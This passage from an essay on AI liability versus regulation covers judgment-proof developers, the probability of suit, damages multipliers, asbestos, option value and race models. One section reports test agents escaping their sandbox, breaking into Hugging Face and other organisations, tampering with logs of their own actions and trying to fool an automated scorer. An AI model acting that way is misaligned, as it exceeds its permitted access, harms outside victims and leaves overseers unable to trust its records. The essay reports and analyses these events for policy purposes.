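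Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass the test easily. Each has net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also make most of their money from advertising, software, shopping or cloud computing, so they would probably still have a large income to pay from after an AI disaster.

Trout finds that younger AI companies could well be unable to pay $20 billion in damages. In mid-2025 Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Their main assets are algorithms, brands and skilled employees, which are hard to turn into cash for victims. Employees can leave for a competitor, since California, where many of them work, does not enforce non-compete agreements. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither was likely to have $20 billion to spare, but either might have been able to raise it from investors.

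His figures for those two companies are now badly out of date. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. A year later the company raised $65 billion in a single funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The $65 billion alone is more than three times Trout's $20 billion.

Victims might not be able to collect $965 billion, or even $65 billion. A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and a court cannot seize profits that nobody has earned yet. The disaster behind the claims would also make those profits less likely. AI companies raise cash in order to spend it. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Record*, an investor newsletter and not a company filing, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's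 cloud services over ten years.

A developer also doesn't necessarily own the computers it uses. The newsletter describes a deal worth roughly $36 billion in which a separate company, set up for the purpose, would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the chips would belong to that company and could not be sold to pay Anthropic's victims. Victims may also be unable to claim assets that a developer owns but has pledged to lenders, because secured creditors rank ahead of accident victims in an ordinary American bankruptcy. Boomhower notes that Texas avoids this problem with oil producers by giving the state first claim on an insolvent producer's assets.

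Rich shareholders do not close the gap, because a shareholder can normally lose what it has invested but does not owe the company's debts. By the newsletter's account, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, but its other assets do not cover Anthropic's liabilities. Whatever the reasons for this arrangement, it resembles the sale of an old well in that a very rich company can share in the profits of a risky activity while a company with fewer assets carries the liability.

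Market value is a better guide to deterrence than to compensation. Armitage explains in the podcast that a firm has reason to declare bankruptcy once its liabilities exceed its expected future profits. Until then, the owners would rather pay and keep the company. Suppose a disaster destroyed 90% of Anthropic's $965 billion value and left it owing $20 billion. The remaining business would be worth about $96 billion before the debt, so the owners could raise the money by selling roughly a fifth of the company, if investors were still willing to buy. The owners therefore have good reason to prevent a $20 billion disaster even if the company does not have $20 billion in cash.

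One reply to the worry about judgment-proof AI companies is that liability deters very rich firms well from all but the largest harms. This fits Shavell's model, in which limited assets matter only for harms that exceed them. It also fits the Texas results, since the largest producers hardly changed their behaviour when the state required bonds.

The reply is right about a very wide range of accidents, but not about those that do more harm than the company can pay for. A company with $1 trillion to lose would treat a pandemic that did $10 trillion of harm as if it did $1 trillion. On Shavell's accident curve, such a pandemic would be ten times as likely as it should be. Trout suggests that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the very largest, to the extent that they share causes. Better security around a dangerous model might well reduce both risks. But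 a precaution that helps only against the largest disasters is worth far less to the company than to everyone else.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem at the leading AI companies. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and his gut answer is no. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, yet he plays down the standard argument for making insurance compulsory. His answer is only an intuition, but if it is correct, it also weakens the case for relying on liability at the richest companies. Executives who would not act much differently with $80 billion at stake may not respond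 much to the threat of damages either.

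## When nobody sues

Even a company worth a trillion dollars has little financial reason to prevent harm it never expects to be held liable for. Shavell's model treats the probability of suit, q, as a single number, but a claim can fail at any of several stages.

Suppose a victim must get through four stages, with a 70% chance at each one if the earlier ones succeed: finding out who did the harm, finding that a lawsuit is worth the expense, getting a court to hear it, and proving the case. Multiplying these chances gives a q of 24%, so about three-quarters of injurers escape liability even though each stage is more likely than not to succeed. If there is no chance of success at one of the stages, q is zero.

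### How claims fail

Many victims never find out who harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company built the system.

Other victims know the injurer but have lost too little to sue. If a faulty AI billing system overcharges a million customers by $50 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no customer will spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer to recover $50.

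Causation can be impossible to prove even when the harm is large and everyone knows the likely source. In most civil cases, claimants must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 150. It caused 50 of them, but nobody can tell which 50, so each patient has a one-in-three chance of being among them. All 150 patients lose, and the company pays nothing. If the chemical had raised the number to 250, each patient's chance would be 60%. All 250 could then win, and the company would pay for 100 cancers it did not cause.

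AI makes causation harder to prove because several parties may stand between the developer's decision and the injury. One firm trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells it as part of a product, and a user gives it instructions, so each can blame the others.

These parties may also be in different countries. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. A patient harmed by bad advice has a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Tran also mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

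Courts do not compensate some kinds of loss. Tort law deals mainly with injured people and damaged property, and van der Merwe and colleagues think it is poorly equipped to handle election interference or damage to the information people rely on. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, but he acknowledges that they have traditionally reserved this form of liability for activities that risk physical harm, rather than data theft or financial loss. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous or indeterminate liability unfair, so the size of a catastrophe can protect the firm that caused it.

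### Asbestos

Harm that takes decades to appear is also hard to sue over. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once widely used in insulation, can scar the lungs and cause cancer, often 20 to 50 years after a person breathes it in. In 1930 two British factory inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. Britain introduced dust controls in asbestos factories the next year, but the controls did not protect the workers who installed the finished insulation.

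Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He sued the manufacturers and died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79,000. Borel had handled several companies' products and nobody could tell whose fibres had made him ill, so the court allowed the jury to hold the companies jointly responsible.

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, according to *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND study by Stephen Carroll and colleagues. Defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, and about 42% of it reached the claimants. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Since the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its debts to victims has paid 10% or less of the agreed value of most claims.

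The asbestos industry was eventually sued, but deterrence depends on what managers expect when they decide how to make a product and whether to add a warning. In the 1930s and 1940s, asbestos managers had little reason to expect lawsuits.

Even a payment that is certain has less effect if it is decades away. A firm that requires a 10% annual return treats a $1 million payment due in 30 years as a cost of about $57,000 today. A society that discounts the future at 3% a year would treat a $1 million loss on the same date as a cost of about $412,000. This gap weakens the firm's incentive as much as a q of 14% would. The comparison leaves out the likelihood that the managers will have retired by then and that the firm may no longer exist.

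Regulators were slow too. The United States had no general federal limit on workplace exposure to asbestos until 1971, and Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

### Multiplying the damages

If four out of five injurers escape, a court could make the fifth pay five times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, give the general rule. An injurer that faces an award D with probability q expects to pay qD. To make this equal the harm h, the court should set

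D = h/q

If q is 0.2, the award for $100 million of harm should be $500 million. The victim could receive $100 million and the state could keep the other $400 million without changing the injurer's incentive.

The table applies the rule to harm of $100 million done by a firm with assets of $1 billion.

| Probability of suit | Award needed | Expected payment without the multiplier | Expected payment with it |
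|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2% | $5 billion | $2 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100,000 | $1 million |

The multiplier works perfectly until the award exceeds the firm's assets. After that, a larger award makes no difference. With assets y, the expected payment is

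q · min(h/q, y) = min(h, qy)

Without the multiplier, the expected payment is q · min(h, y). If h is greater than y, as it is by definition when harm is catastrophic, both expressions equal qy and the multiplier adds nothing. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 harm, an injurer with $100,000 and a 50% chance of suit would face an award of $2,000,000 instead of $1,000,000. It would still lose only $100,000 if sued, and an accident would still be 20 times as likely as it should be.

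American law also limits punitive damages, the part of an award meant to punish rather than compensate. In 2003 the Supreme Court said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. That allows a total award of about ten times the harm, which is enough to make up for a q of 10% but not one much lower.

To estimate q, a court also has to estimate how many cases never came to light. If it thinks q is 2% when it is really 1%, the award will be half what it should be. A multiplier based on the average firm's chance of being caught also favors firms that are unusually good at hiding evidence. Courts should therefore use a higher multiplier for firms that conceal harm. They should use little or no multiplier for a firm that reports harm nobody would otherwise have traced to it, because the full multiplier would punish its honesty by making it pay many times the harm.

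### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's own investigation. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

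For about a week after the attack on Hugging Face peaked, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement without a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its security team had more than 17,000 recorded attack events to work from. A small business without such a team would probably have had even less chance of identifying the attacker.

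*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers as well as Hugging Face. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of them might never have found out otherwise. At about that time, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. OpenAI therefore could not yet count its agents' intrusions, and a court applying the 1/q rule would need to know what share of such intrusions goes undetected.

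METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents had put considerable effort into tampering with logs of their own actions. Forlini reports that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. A court would have to rely on the same kind of records as evidence.

In some ways this was an easy case. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity, admitted responsibility and gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts. Porcaro describes the data known to have been compromised by late July as fairly benign. If someone instead downloads a model and runs agents on rented computers, the developer has no logs to search and may never learn of an attack.

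Hugging Face, OpenAI's best-known victim, did not sue even after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked instead for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). If OpenAI agreed, the cost would deter it much as damages would. But companies that do business with each other may have reasons to settle for less than the full value of the harm, and an agreement between them doesn't compensate other victims.

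### Raising the chance of suit

Governments and courts can raise q, and defenders of liability can reasonably argue for trying this before abandoning liability. Class actions, public prosecutors, record-keeping rules and changes to the burden of proof each help with a different stage of a claim.

A class action combines many similar claims into one, so it could turn the million $50 overcharges into a $50 million case that a law firm would take. Class actions work less well when victims' situations differ. In 1997 and 1999 the US Supreme Court rejected two huge asbestos settlements, partly because people who were already ill had different interests from those who might become ill later.

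Public prosecutors can sue even when no victim wants to. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of gains, and a court order to stop the harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

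At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000. A $100 million penalty would require 40,000 violations. A court might find that many if it counted every person the company misled, but the penalty would then depend on the size of the audience rather than the damage. A court order could matter more than the money. LASST, a public-interest law group, had already asked for one in a September suit, which OpenAI calls meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order works much like regulation, except that a judge imposes it on one company after something has gone wrong.

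Prosecutors also need evidence. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A duty to keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do, and to hand them over on request, would help prosecutors and private victims. This duty is a form of ex ante regulation, since a firm has to start keeping the logs before anyone knows whether there will be a case. It would not work against people who run downloaded models and ignore it.

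Courts can also relax the rules on proof. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, after exposure at several employers, and none could prove which employer's fibres had caused it. Britain's highest court allowed them to recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully added to the risk. Tran describes similar ideas for AI, including rules that presume a system was defective unless the company shows otherwise. Under such rules, some firms will pay for harm they did not cause, and careful firms may abandon useful products as a result.

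These measures would help people with small losses or weak evidence a lot, but they would be less help to victims in countries whose courts cannot reach the developer, or to those who fall ill after the firm has closed. They also work only if someone has suffered a loss the law recognises.

### Harm with no plaintiff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. On this account, economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, competition pushes firms and states to rely on it, and they have less reason to keep people satisfied. Changes in one institution can speed up changes in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can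 lobby for laws that make replacement easier. Eventually, people may no longer have enough economic or political power to reverse the process.

Suppose a welfare office lets an AI system draft its decisions, then lets it decide routine cases, and finally stops employing anyone who could check the system's work. Applicants might get faster and more accurate decisions at every step. Someone wrongly refused a benefit could still appeal or sue, but nobody could sue over the office no longer employing anyone who understands its decisions, or over a thousand other offices having made the same choice.

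Better procedure would not help here. The logs would record the system working as intended. A class action would include the whole population, but no member could put a figure on the loss. A prosecutor would struggle to find a law that anyone had broken. The probability of being held liable, q, is therefore zero, and no damages multiplier can correct for that.

The argument is a forecast and could be wrong. Voters might keep control of the institutions that use AI, perhaps with the help of good AI advice, and then there would be no harm to deter. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, liability would offer no protection, because no firm would expect to pay for its part in the change.

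Regulation would not necessarily do better. Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked American executive order concentrated on measurable risks and so neglected AI's subtler effects on public debate. Regulators, like courts, can overlook harm that is hard to measure. But a legislature can act without a plaintiff or a figure for damages. For instance, it could require the welfare office to keep enough trained staff to review the system's decisions. It could not use Shavell's formula to calculate how many, because nobody knows what value to give h.

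## When the harm cannot be undone

The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict could be permanent. Liability looks badly suited to permanent harm because payment comes only afterwards. This impression conflates four separate claims: money cannot make up for some losses, nobody may be left to sue or to pay, courts cannot learn from a first case that is also the last, and waiting has value when a mistake would be permanent.

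Sunstein (2008) shows in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning than "permanent", because every loss is permanent in a sense. Nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis, for example. One meaning he considers is that some things differ in kind from money. On this view, someone who would be just as happy with a cheque as with a living species of tiger misunderstands what the species is.

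Irreversible harm is a serious problem for compensation but a smaller one for deterrence, since the fine that Shavell proposes for such losses would still give a firm a reason to prevent them. American courts do treat such losses differently in one respect. Like regulators, they can act before the harm occurs, by issuing a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity before trial, if the plaintiff would otherwise probably suffer irreparable harm. As Sunstein notes, the harm must be serious as well as permanent.

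An accident that destroyed the firm, the courts and the victims together would leave nobody to bring a suit, so the threat of liability could not deter it. The firm would still have a reason to protect its own survival, though competition can weaken even that motive.

Courts also need a series of cases to work out what due care requires. Sunstein describes narrow rulings, which settle one dispute and leave related questions undecided, as a way for judges to keep their options open. This works only if later disputes arise. Asbestos law developed over decades and hundreds of thousands of claims, but a court could not revise the standard of care after an accident that ended civilisation. Regulators would also have no earlier catastrophe to learn from, but they can order tests and study near misses.

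### What waiting is worth

The economic case for waiting goes back to two articles from 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Only planners who spare the trees can change their minds later. Sparing a forest for now therefore has an extra benefit if planners expect to learn more about what it is worth. Economists call this benefit option value or quasi-option value.

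Suppose a firm could deploy an AI system now. With probability 0.9 the system is safe and society gains 100. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and society loses 600 for good. Waiting costs 10 and reveals which case holds, so the firm can then deploy a safe system and drop a dangerous one. The expected results for society are:

Deploy now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

Wait: 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

Society should wait, even though deploying now is better than never deploying. In general, option value is the average result of making the best choice in each case, minus the result of the single choice that is best on average (Fisher 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). Here it is 90 − 30 = 60, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than 60. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the average and so missed this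 value.

The result doesn't require any dislike of risk, but it does require the harm to be permanent. Suppose the firm could switch off a dangerous system after it had done only 20 of damage. Deploying now would then be worth 90 − 2 = 88, and society would do better to deploy and find out whether the system is dangerous. People seem to understand the principle. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that strongly supports Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will commit less today.

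Suppose the firm receives the whole gain of 100 and is certain to be sued if the system does harm. Its choice then depends on how much it can lose.

| Decision-maker | Deploy now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 30 | 80 | Wait |
| Firm able to pay 600 | 30 | 80 | Wait |
| Firm able to lose only 50 | 85 | 80 | Deploy now |

The firm that can pay in full waits without any order from a regulator. The poorer firm counts the danger as 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than the 10 that waiting costs, so it deploys. Irreversibility therefore defeats liability here only together with inability to pay. The firm does not even need enough to cover the whole loss. Anything above 100 is enough to make it wait, because a one-in-ten chance of losing more than 100 costs it more than 10. (A rich firm that expected to escape suit nine times out of ten would behave like the poor one.)

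A regulator who makes the poorer firm wait improves the outcome for society by 50. The regulator can do this without knowing whether the system is safe, as long as it knows that waiting sacrifices little and is likely to reveal something. Even if the test caught only half of dangerous systems, with no false alarms, waiting would be worth 50, compared with 30 for deploying at once. Waiting would be worse than deploying at once only if the test caught fewer than one in six.

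People may learn nothing by waiting, though. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes information that people can get without going ahead from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest while it stands, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field contains oil. In the AI example, if only deployment could show whether the system was dangerous, waiting would cost 10 and provide no information.

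A small trial is often the best answer in such cases. Suppose a trial at one-tenth of full scale reveals whether the system is dangerous, does one-tenth of the harm if it is, and loses 10 through delay. It is worth 90 − 6 − 10 = 74, almost as much as a perfect test without deployment. But the harm has to shrink with the trial, and a small release of a contagious pathogen may do as much damage as a large one.

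### Racing under a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can remove people's incentive to avoid causing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including them. Without a race, one might expect the danger to their own lives to make them careful whatever the law. In the model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

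V is the value of a working system, and in the simplest version the leader gets all of it. Deployment costs the leader I. The system does what its developers intend with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. The two rivals' expected payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower also suffers the catastrophe, so the same term appears in both lines and cancels when a rival compares them. Each rival therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

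Suppose π is 80%, I is $8 billion and D is $400 billion. Each rival then wants to deploy first once the system is worth more than $10 billion. At a value of $50 billion, the leader expects to lose $48 billion and the follower expects to lose $80 billion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow.

Without a rival, the leader would wait until its own expected payoff was positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or $110 billion. Tan calls the range between $10 billion and $110 billion the "suicide region" because a rival deploys there even though it expects a loss. A planner who cared about both rivals would count D twice and wait until V exceeded $210 billion. The table shows how these thresholds change with the size of the catastrophe.

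| Loss to each rival | Threshold in a race | Threshold without a rival | Threshold for a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| $400 billion | $10 billion | $110 billion | $210 billion |
| $4 trillion | $10 billion | $1,010 billion | $2,010 billion |

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a country that holds back from a first strike expects to survive, so the harm from nuclear war weighs only against striking. In Tan's race, a country that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistake.

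Tan's remedy is a payment that only the leader can lose. If the leader must pay an extra amount P when the system fails, the race threshold rises to

(I + (1 − π)P)/π

A payment of $100 billion raises the threshold from $10 billion to $35 billion. P has to be $800 billion, or twice D, to raise the threshold to the planner's $210 billion. The leader's own loss still cancels, so the payment has to account for the losses of both rivals.

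A payment due only after the catastrophe would not deter anyone because, as Tan puts it, there would be "no one alive to pay out". The leader therefore has to hand over the money before deployment, for instance to an independent custodian. But a deposit forfeited only in a catastrophe would not deter a leader who expects to die in it, since they could not use a refund anyway. The forfeit must therefore be triggered before any catastrophe. Tan proposes that the leader lose the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything then goes wrong.

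That trigger makes the deposit much more powerful than the formula suggests. In the formula, the leader loses the deposit only when the system fails, which happens 20% of the time. If the leader is certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate, the threshold becomes (I + P)/π, and a $160 billion deposit has the same effect as an $800 billion deposit forfeited only on failure. Although Tan calls this private liability, a penalty for deploying without a certificate is a form of ex ante regulation. It works only if the certifier can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

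Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller one would still raise the threshold. It would also reduce the risk of extinction if the same faults cause both survivable and fatal disasters. Another remedy is to promise the follower a share S of the prize's value, which changes the race threshold to I/((1 − 2S)π). In the example, a guaranteed share of about 48% would raise the threshold to $210 billion without any deposit, provided the follower believed the leader would keep the promise.

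The result depends most on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the other deploys with probability r. A rival that waits then has some chance of avoiding the catastrophe altogether, and the threshold is

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π

This figure is Tan's $10 billion when r is 100%, and it rises to $20 billion at 90% and $60 billion at 50%. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose before the race begins and restraint can last if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the value of being first. A licence rule must bind both rivals to lower r for each of them, because a rival bound alone gets no assurance about the other.

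Tan's basic model also assumes the two systems are equally safe. If one rival believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 78%, its threshold falls from $10 billion to zero, because leading seems to reduce everyone's risk. If it expects the other to take more time and reach 90%, its threshold rises to $60 billion. A large shared catastrophe can therefore encourage rivals to rush or to wait, depending on whose system each expects to be safer.

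Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that everyone survives, would not slow the race, since it would mainly raise estimates of D. A warning shot should also lower estimates of π, but in the example a fall from 80% to 50% raises the threshold only from $10 billion to $16 billion. It could have a much larger effect by persuading governments to change the rules, as Tan accepts, or by convincing each rival that the other had become more cautious.

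### Very unlikely, very large losses

All these calculations use known probabilities. Martin Weitzman, who had compared pollution limits with pollution taxes in the 1970s, later asked what to do about disasters so far outside experience that nobody can know the odds. His main example was climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) uses 22 scientific studies to estimate a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman called these figures unbelievably crude, and his argument starts from the fact that any such estimates must be.

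People learn a lot from experience about ordinary outcomes but little about extreme ones, because extreme ones rarely happen. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and an analyst knows exactly how widely they vary. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations worse than average is then about one in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the variation from about ten observations, the appropriate curve has a fatter tail, and the chance rises to roughly one in 3,700. The two curves look much alike near the middle, where most of the evidence is.

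Weitzman combined fat tails with the ordinary assumption that a given loss hurts poorer people more. Under these assumptions, as disasters get worse, their harm grows faster than their probability shrinks. He concluded, in what he called the dismal theorem, that there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends on the cap.

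In one of Weitzman's examples, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. He expresses the value of survival as a multiple of consumption per person. If the multiple is 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. A multiple of 100, roughly what economists use for a single human life, gives 33%, and a multiple of 10,000 gives 98%. Data on past accidents would not show which multiple is right.

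A firm cannot lose more than its assets, so the extreme losses that dominate Weitzman's calculation barely affect the firm's own calculation. Liability is therefore least effective for the outcomes his analysis gives the most weight.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem. Nordhaus's objection does not refute the more modest claim that small and poorly known probabilities of enormous losses can dominate a decision.

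Weitzman applied the argument more strongly to some potential catastrophes than to others. His 2009 list included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change much more worrying than the rest. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which gave him some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. He therefore wanted to judge each case by how much people already know about the limits of the damage. That test is useful for AI too, although his ranking predates today's systems and offers little evidence about them.

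### When precaution does permanent harm

Delay and bans can also cause irreversible losses. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. He pointed out that money spent on clean energy is as hard to recover as greenhouse gases are to remove. Sunstein adds that limits on fossil fuels might lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry their own permanent risks. If every option carries some risk of irreversible harm, a rule against taking such risks forbids all of them.

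Delay can also cause permanent losses, though Tan calls its costs "recoverable and finite". If an AI system would have found a cure for a fatal disease, some patients will die during the delay. Such losses belong in the cost of waiting. That cost was 10 in the example of the firm with the AI system. Waiting would still be right if these losses raised it to 50, but at 70 society should deploy at once and accept the one-in-ten chance of disaster.

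A permanent ban is a much stronger measure than a delay. In the same example it yields 0, compared with 30 from deploying immediately and 80 from waiting. If nobody could learn anything more, a ban would be better than deployment only if the chance of danger were above one in seven. That threshold would fall to about 1.6% if the possible loss were 6,000 instead of 600.

The prospect of better science does not always justify caution today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how much of a possibly toxic substance people should consume while scientists are still investigating it. The prospect of learning more is a reason to keep exposure low for now, but later knowledge also lets people correct mistakes, which makes present exposure less dangerous. Gollier and colleagues found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's tendency to save against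 uncertainty is strong enough compared with their dislike of risk.

By Fisher and Hanemann's account, Arrow and Fisher treated the lost option as one more cost to weigh against an irreversible project's benefits. They never claimed that such projects should not go ahead. For a regulator, this favours delays that produce information over delays that only postpone a decision. If an order requires a six-month wait for the results of a named test, people can compare the cost of waiting with what the test might reveal. An order to wait until a technology is safe has no time limit, and its cost keeps growing even if nobody is doing the research that would end the delay.

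## What regulators do not know, and the case for using both tools

An order to wait for a specific test helps only if the regulator has chosen an informative test. Any safety standard likewise depends on what regulators know, and critics of regulation doubt that regulators know enough.

In Shavell's numerical example, the regulator cannot tell a party that might do $10,000 of harm from one that might do $100,000. Its uniform standard of $86.12 therefore costs $1.50 more per party than ideal care would. If the regulator could tell which parties pose more than the average harm of $55,000, it could set a standard of $89.62 for them and $80.86 for the rest, and the loss would fall to 58 cents per party.

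Sorting does not help a regulator that doesn't know what a good precaution looks like. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) identifies this problem in a draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody can check data for errors without independent knowledge of the truth, and no developer can get complete data when paywalls or privacy law block access to some of it. Even a perfect dataset goes out of date. The draft also relied on human oversight, but people cannot review every output of a large system, a sample will probably miss rare failures, and a human may react too late to prevent harm.

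Rules also become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, criticises laws that apply only to models above some technical threshold, and would regulate companies instead of models. As the technology improves, a fixed threshold covers more small firms that may struggle to comply. It can also miss important models. Reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to a second stage of training, were clearly among the most advanced when they appeared, but many existing thresholds would not have covered them.

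An agency may also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Ball points out that this can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the firms about a technical subject find it hard not to defer to them. With AI, he worries at least as much about other lobbies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and a central agency would give them one place to press for protection, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. An agency under both kinds of pressure could regulate the dangers of AI too loosely while restricting its competition with these groups.

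Even a well-designed agency may lack money. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips. Although these controls often won support from both parties, Ball reports that Congress did not give the bureau the funding it needed and that the bureau relied on outdated computer systems.

Finally, inspections cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of restaurant sprinklers. A system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Suppose it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has one. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire, so the average cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow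 the gap, because with a fine of $100,000, inspecting about 2% of restaurants would be enough to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

This objection weakens as the possible harm grows. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 harm, liability cost society $160 more per party than an ideal standard, so a $500 inspection would not have been worthwhile. With a $10 million harm, the difference was about $1,937, and the inspection would easily have paid for itself. Ball also notes that only a few firms build the most advanced AI, so a regulator would have few to inspect. For catastrophic risks, ignorance and capture are more serious objections than cost.

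### Critics of AI rules disagree about liability

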